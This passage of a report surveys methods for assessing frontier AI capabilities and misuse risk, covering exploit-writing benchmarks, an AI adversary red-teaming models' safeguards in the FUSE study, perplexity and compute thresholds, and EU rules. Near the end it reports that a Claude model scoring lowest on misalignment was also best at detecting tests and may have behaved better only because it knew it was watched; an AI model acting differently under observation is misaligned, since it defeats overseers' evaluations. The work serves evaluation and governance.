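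An AUROC of 0.80 still means that the method puts one pair in five in the wrong order. AUROC also measures only the order, so a method that overestimated every chance of success by half would get the same score. That method would mislead an assessor who needed to know whether the chance of success was 2% or 3%.

ADeLe has one clear advantage over a general factor, which is that the ADeLe Team fixed its scales beforehand. Factor analysis finds abilities by looking at differences between models, so it can't find an ability that all current models have or that all of them lack, such as a dangerous skill no model has yet. The ADeLe Team also point out that the Epoch Capabilities Index changes its scale as new models and benchmarks are added.

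The same ratings can show whether a benchmark tests what its designers intended. The team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were said to measure with the ones they actually measured. The best, a science benchmark called SciBench, had an overlap of 40%. Nine had no overlap, including one named "Reasoning". These results depend on the team's own scales, but they are consistent with the poor record on construct validity that Bean and colleagues found.

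The 15 models are now old. The newest OpenAI model was o1, and the team acknowledge that much more powerful models and agents have come out since they developed the method. The profile also depends on how much effort the testers put into elicitation. Someone has to describe a task before anyone can rate it, so ADeLe helps with untested skills far more than with unforeseen misuses. Once someone discovers a new misuse, though, assessors could rate its steps without first building a test.

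### Real work and ladders of difficulty

Assessors can also give a model real work that nobody has done yet. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, asking it to find unknown flaws in real software and write exploits for them. Such work has no answer key to leak and no maximum score, so a model can show skills its testers did not expect. But nobody knows how many flaws the software contains, so assessors can't turn the number found into a success rate. Repeating the test fairly with another model is also hard after developers have repaired the flaws.

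Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it in April. By late May, they had results from three harder benchmarks.

ExploitBench, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It divides exploit writing into 16 abilities, grouped into five tiers. At the bottom, the model only has to reach or trigger the flaw. Higher up, it must gain some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, then escape the sandbox, and finally run arbitrary code in the V8 process. A program checks each ability and rearranges the memory between checks so that a model can't pass by reusing an address it saw earlier.

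Every model could trigger the flaws, but only models since Claude Opus 4.6 made any progress inside the sandbox, and only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it. Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached that tier with the standard scaffold, although one did on two flaws with a private scaffold.

A ladder like this gives credit for partial progress, so it is more informative about a model like Opus 4.6 than Anthropic's Firefox test is. But the rungs may not be equally far apart. Mythos Preview went from the middle of the ladder to the top in one generation, so a model's position shows what it still has to learn, but not how long that will take.

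ExploitGym, a larger benchmark from several universities, has 898 repaired flaws. The model has two hours to break in and retrieve a hidden flag. Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times through the flaw it was given, and 226 times counting break-ins through other flaws. Opus 4.6's figures were 15 and 36. So Mythos Preview used a flaw the testers had not assigned in nearly a third of its successes, and Opus 4.6 did so in more than half.

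Testers who counted only the intended route would have missed those successes. Checking for the harmful result, whatever the method, is an easy way to make a test depend less on the testers' imagination, but they still have to think of the result and be able to recognise it. The main ExploitGym runs also had security defences switched off, so the counts don't measure how often a real attack would succeed.

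The third benchmark, SCONE-bench, measures how much simulated money a model can steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues used 12 exploits that became public after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. With eight attempts at each, Mythos Preview stole $35 million, $15 million more than the next model. It exploited all 12 contracts, so the test had almost reached its limit as soon as Anthropic ran it. The researchers calculate that the amount their recent models steal has doubled every 0.7 months, but a total based on 12 contracts can depend heavily on one or two that hold a lot of money.

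Experts who examine a model's attempts can learn things that its score doesn't record. For example, Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's developers, had once discussed a plan of attack with another specialist, and they dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out that plan without any public information on the technique.

These methods are much better than puzzles at measuring a skill that assessors already worry about, but less useful for identifying new concerns. They also suit software much better than laboratory work, where each attempt could take weeks.

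### Measuring the path to harm

A person who wants to cause harm needs a model that has the relevant knowledge, shares it and gives usable answers. Separate tests of these properties usually use different models and scales, so their results are hard to combine. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured all three on 12 commercial models, using chemistry and biology questions.

The researchers first measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. An AI agent playing the adversary then tested each model's defences over several turns. In the last stage, the researchers asked open-ended questions and scored how often the model gave a harmful answer and how usable those answers were. They assumed an adversary with a general scientific education and access to a commercial service, but no special expertise or laboratory.

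Models with similar knowledge differed a lot in how well they resisted, and those that resisted well gave no less usable answers when they complied. The correlations between the three measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, which fits the claim that they measure different things. But this evidence is weak because, with only 12 models, the true correlations could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.8.

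Jin and colleagues do not combine the results into a single score, partly because a rare but very useful answer differs from a common but vague one. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests, with an average usefulness of 80 out of 100, and another gives them to 30%, with an average usefulness of 40. The average harm per request is 0.02 × 80 = 1.6 for the first model and 0.30 × 40 = 12 for the second. An assessor concerned with casual misuse should worry more about the second. But a person who made 100 independent requests to the first model would have a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, and one very useful answer might be enough for their purpose.

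A language model assigned the scores. On a 100-point scale, it gave scores about 24 points higher than three human experts did for defence and 18 points higher for harm. Its rankings agreed reasonably well with theirs, so the researchers use the scores to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. FUSE also leaves out long agent tasks and anything that happens in the physical world.

How much danger a model adds depends on how close the user already is to being able to cause harm. In the earlier example of a four-step project, a model raised a novice's chance of finishing from about 0.6% to 3.6%. A skilled person might have a 90% chance of completing the last step, compared with the novice's 5%. The same help would raise that person's chance of finishing from 0.5³ × 0.9 ≈ 11% to 0.9³ × 0.9 ≈ 66%. Both people become nearly six times as likely to succeed, but the novice's chance rises by 3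 percentage points and the skilled person's by 54. An assessor who considers only novices would miss most of the danger in this case, unless novices are much more numerous.

Safeguards can hide this danger without removing it. Jin and colleagues found that some services silently dropped requests, up to 78.6% of them in one measurement. Testers who counted these as refusals by the model would have credited it with blocking done by a separate filter.

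The best remedy is to report results with and without safeguards. Suppose two models each complete 5% of a set of dangerous tasks with safeguards on. With safeguards off, the first completes 10% and the second 80%. They look equally safe to an ordinary user, but a stolen copy of the second would be far more dangerous. Jin and colleagues could not make this comparison fully because they tested commercial services from outside. Normally only the developer can provide a version without refusals, and it must keep that version secure.

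FUSE helps assessors match a skill to the people who could use it and the obstacles they face, but it doesn't tell assessors which misuse to look for. It needs new questions and scoring rules for each new danger, and has so far been tested only in a small cybersecurity pilot with three models.

### Releasing to a few users first

A developer can reduce the harm from a mistaken assessment by limiting who gets a new model. Anthropic did this when it reserved Mythos Preview for defensive work under a scheme called Project Glasswing. If the model had skills that Anthropic had missed, defenders would probably be the first to discover them.

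This deals more directly with unforeseen misuse than any test does, because it shuts out most of the people who would choose a harmful goal. But it gives defenders only a short head start. Cheng and colleagues expected in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would become widely available within 6 to 12 months, and a developer cannot control the release of its competitors' models.

A limited release also tells the developer very little about how people would misuse a model after a general release. Defenders who search their own code may discover that the model is unexpectedly good at some kind of attack, but they won't use it to run a dating scam or plan a surveillance system. The developer has to learn about such misuse later, by monitoring a wider group of users.

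Anthropic has also set up a Cyber Verification Program, which lets it block suspicious requests more strictly without cutting off people who defend their own software. CyberDualEval showed that the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. Verifying the user helps because it gives some information about purpose that the request itself can't provide. It won't catch a verified user who misuses the access, or someone who steals the account.

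Monitoring improves an assessment only if the developer acts on the findings. A new type of misuse should lead to a new threat profile and new tests. Better elicitation methods or lower prices are a good reason to repeat old tests. If the new results are bad, a developer that has kept the weights private can restrict access again.

### A yardstick without tasks

All these methods begin with tasks or users. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and requires neither tasks nor users.

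A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, testers look up the probability that the model gave to each token that did come next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, its log-perplexity on them would be (0.69 + 0.22 + 1.61) / 3 ≈ 0.84. Lower is better. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss when they measure it after this stage and before reinforcement learning.

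Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on code they had not seen in training. It was 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. This means the models gave the correct next token a typical probability (geometric mean) of about 40%, 47% and 48%. He expects "further transformative capabilities" to appear between about 0.68 and 0.70, or a typical probability of about 50%. The gap between the November model and 0.70 is roughly the same as the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the November model.

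He doesn't know what those capabilities will be and writes that "we may not be testing for them today". Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central proposal, under which developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that eight days later OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called more broadly for limits on how smart AI gets, with safeguards required before each step up.

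If better prediction tends to bring new abilities, a large improvement in perplexity is a reason to look for untested skills, even when scores on the listed dangerous tasks haven't changed. Developers can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning, and it doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark. But it doesn't indicate which skills to look for. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level.

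Log-perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 80 for each. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 160, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.50. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignored this difference would make Anthropic's models look closer to dangerous. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would largely fix this, provided everyone used the same text.

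### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's figures in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The most serious problem is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The table compares log-perplexity with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, using figures from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article.

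| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was clearly more capable. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

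o3's advantage over GPT-4o was real and large, but perplexity reflected almost none of it, so an assessor who relied on perplexity alone would have missed it. The index consists of known benchmarks, so it can't show whether perplexity reflects skills that no benchmark measures.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of this blind spot from 19 open reasoning models. He adjusted for differences in how the models divide text and predicted each model's index score from its perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the same held for leading closed models, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a strict limit on perplexity would at most halve the rate of progress. Such a limit would also give companies a strong reason to put more effort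 into whatever it didn't cover.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily make their models' perplexity look worse, for example by changing how training ends or adding a second training objective. This would cost them almost nothing, since customers don't pay for low perplexity. To make a model do worse on a general capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or hide what the model can do. Davidmanheim agrees that someone could sabotage perplexity on a particular dataset, but thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game.

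Finally, Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. If one of Anthropic's thousands of training environments rewards the wrong behaviour, heavy training can amplify that behaviour. His evidence that better pretraining makes models safer is preliminary. In automated tests of four recent Claude models, the largest had the lowest score for misaligned behaviour (2.67, against 3.19 for the smallest). It was also the best at detecting that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it detected the test.

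According to 机器之心, Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also supports letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised. He would have companies wait a number of days before a new model helps with research on the next one, which would extend staged release to a company's own staff. Anthropic uses the strongest model in its figures internally but has not released it.

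The combination is better than perplexity alone, but it still depends partly on known tasks, because the capability index is built from them. Neither proposal helps much with assessing misuse, because a general measure doesn't reflect who will use a model.

### Training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to make a model, is an even simpler measure. By a standard rule of thumb, the FLOPs needed for pretraining are about 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. A developer can work this out before training starts, without testing the model.

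Laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs to decide which models their safety rules cover. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes training after pretraining. A reply there points out that the largest models could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

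Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing, so a fixed compute threshold catches a smaller share of dangerous models over time. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that regulation would become more complex as capabilities came from sources other than larger pretraining runs. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOPs in any one training run.

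Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible. But a lower threshold would also catch more harmless models, and it would need lowering again as efficiency improved. Compute is much more useful for deciding which models to assess carefully than for deciding what the assessment should conclude.

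### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act uses compute in roughly this way, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs poses "systemic risk". A developer can contest this, and the European Commission can add other models to the category. Developers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

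The Act's definition of systemic risk covers harmful effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable". A developer could argue that a new kind of misuse was neither, but that argument gets weaker with every published misuse report, because misuse that surprised one company becomes foreseeable for the others.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks.

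The code sets a fairly demanding standard for elicitation, under which signatories' testers should try at least as hard as realistic attackers could, for example by using better scaffolds, more compute and further training. This is similar to testing against a bounding adversary, and it relies on the same guesses about attackers. Signatories also have to monitor their models after release and revise their safety reports when the original reasons for accepting a risk no longer hold. For their most capable models, they normally have to revise the reports at least every six months. That is a sensible minimum, but six months is a long time given how suddenly Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits appeared.

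The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model's sale or fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A regulator that can run its own tests depends less on the developer's choice of tasks, if it has enough staff and expertise to choose better ones.

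Signatories to the code are asked to define measurable levels of risk, but company frameworks rarely give a number for the unacceptable level. They usually describe an event instead, as in the Frontier Model Forum's example. Even Anthropic's mark of 0.80 on its long virology tasks is not itself a danger threshold. Numerical thresholds would make it easier for outsiders to tell when a company had broken its own rules. But to set them well, companies would need to know how test scores relate to harm, and the laboratory trial with novices suggests that they don't yet know this in biology.
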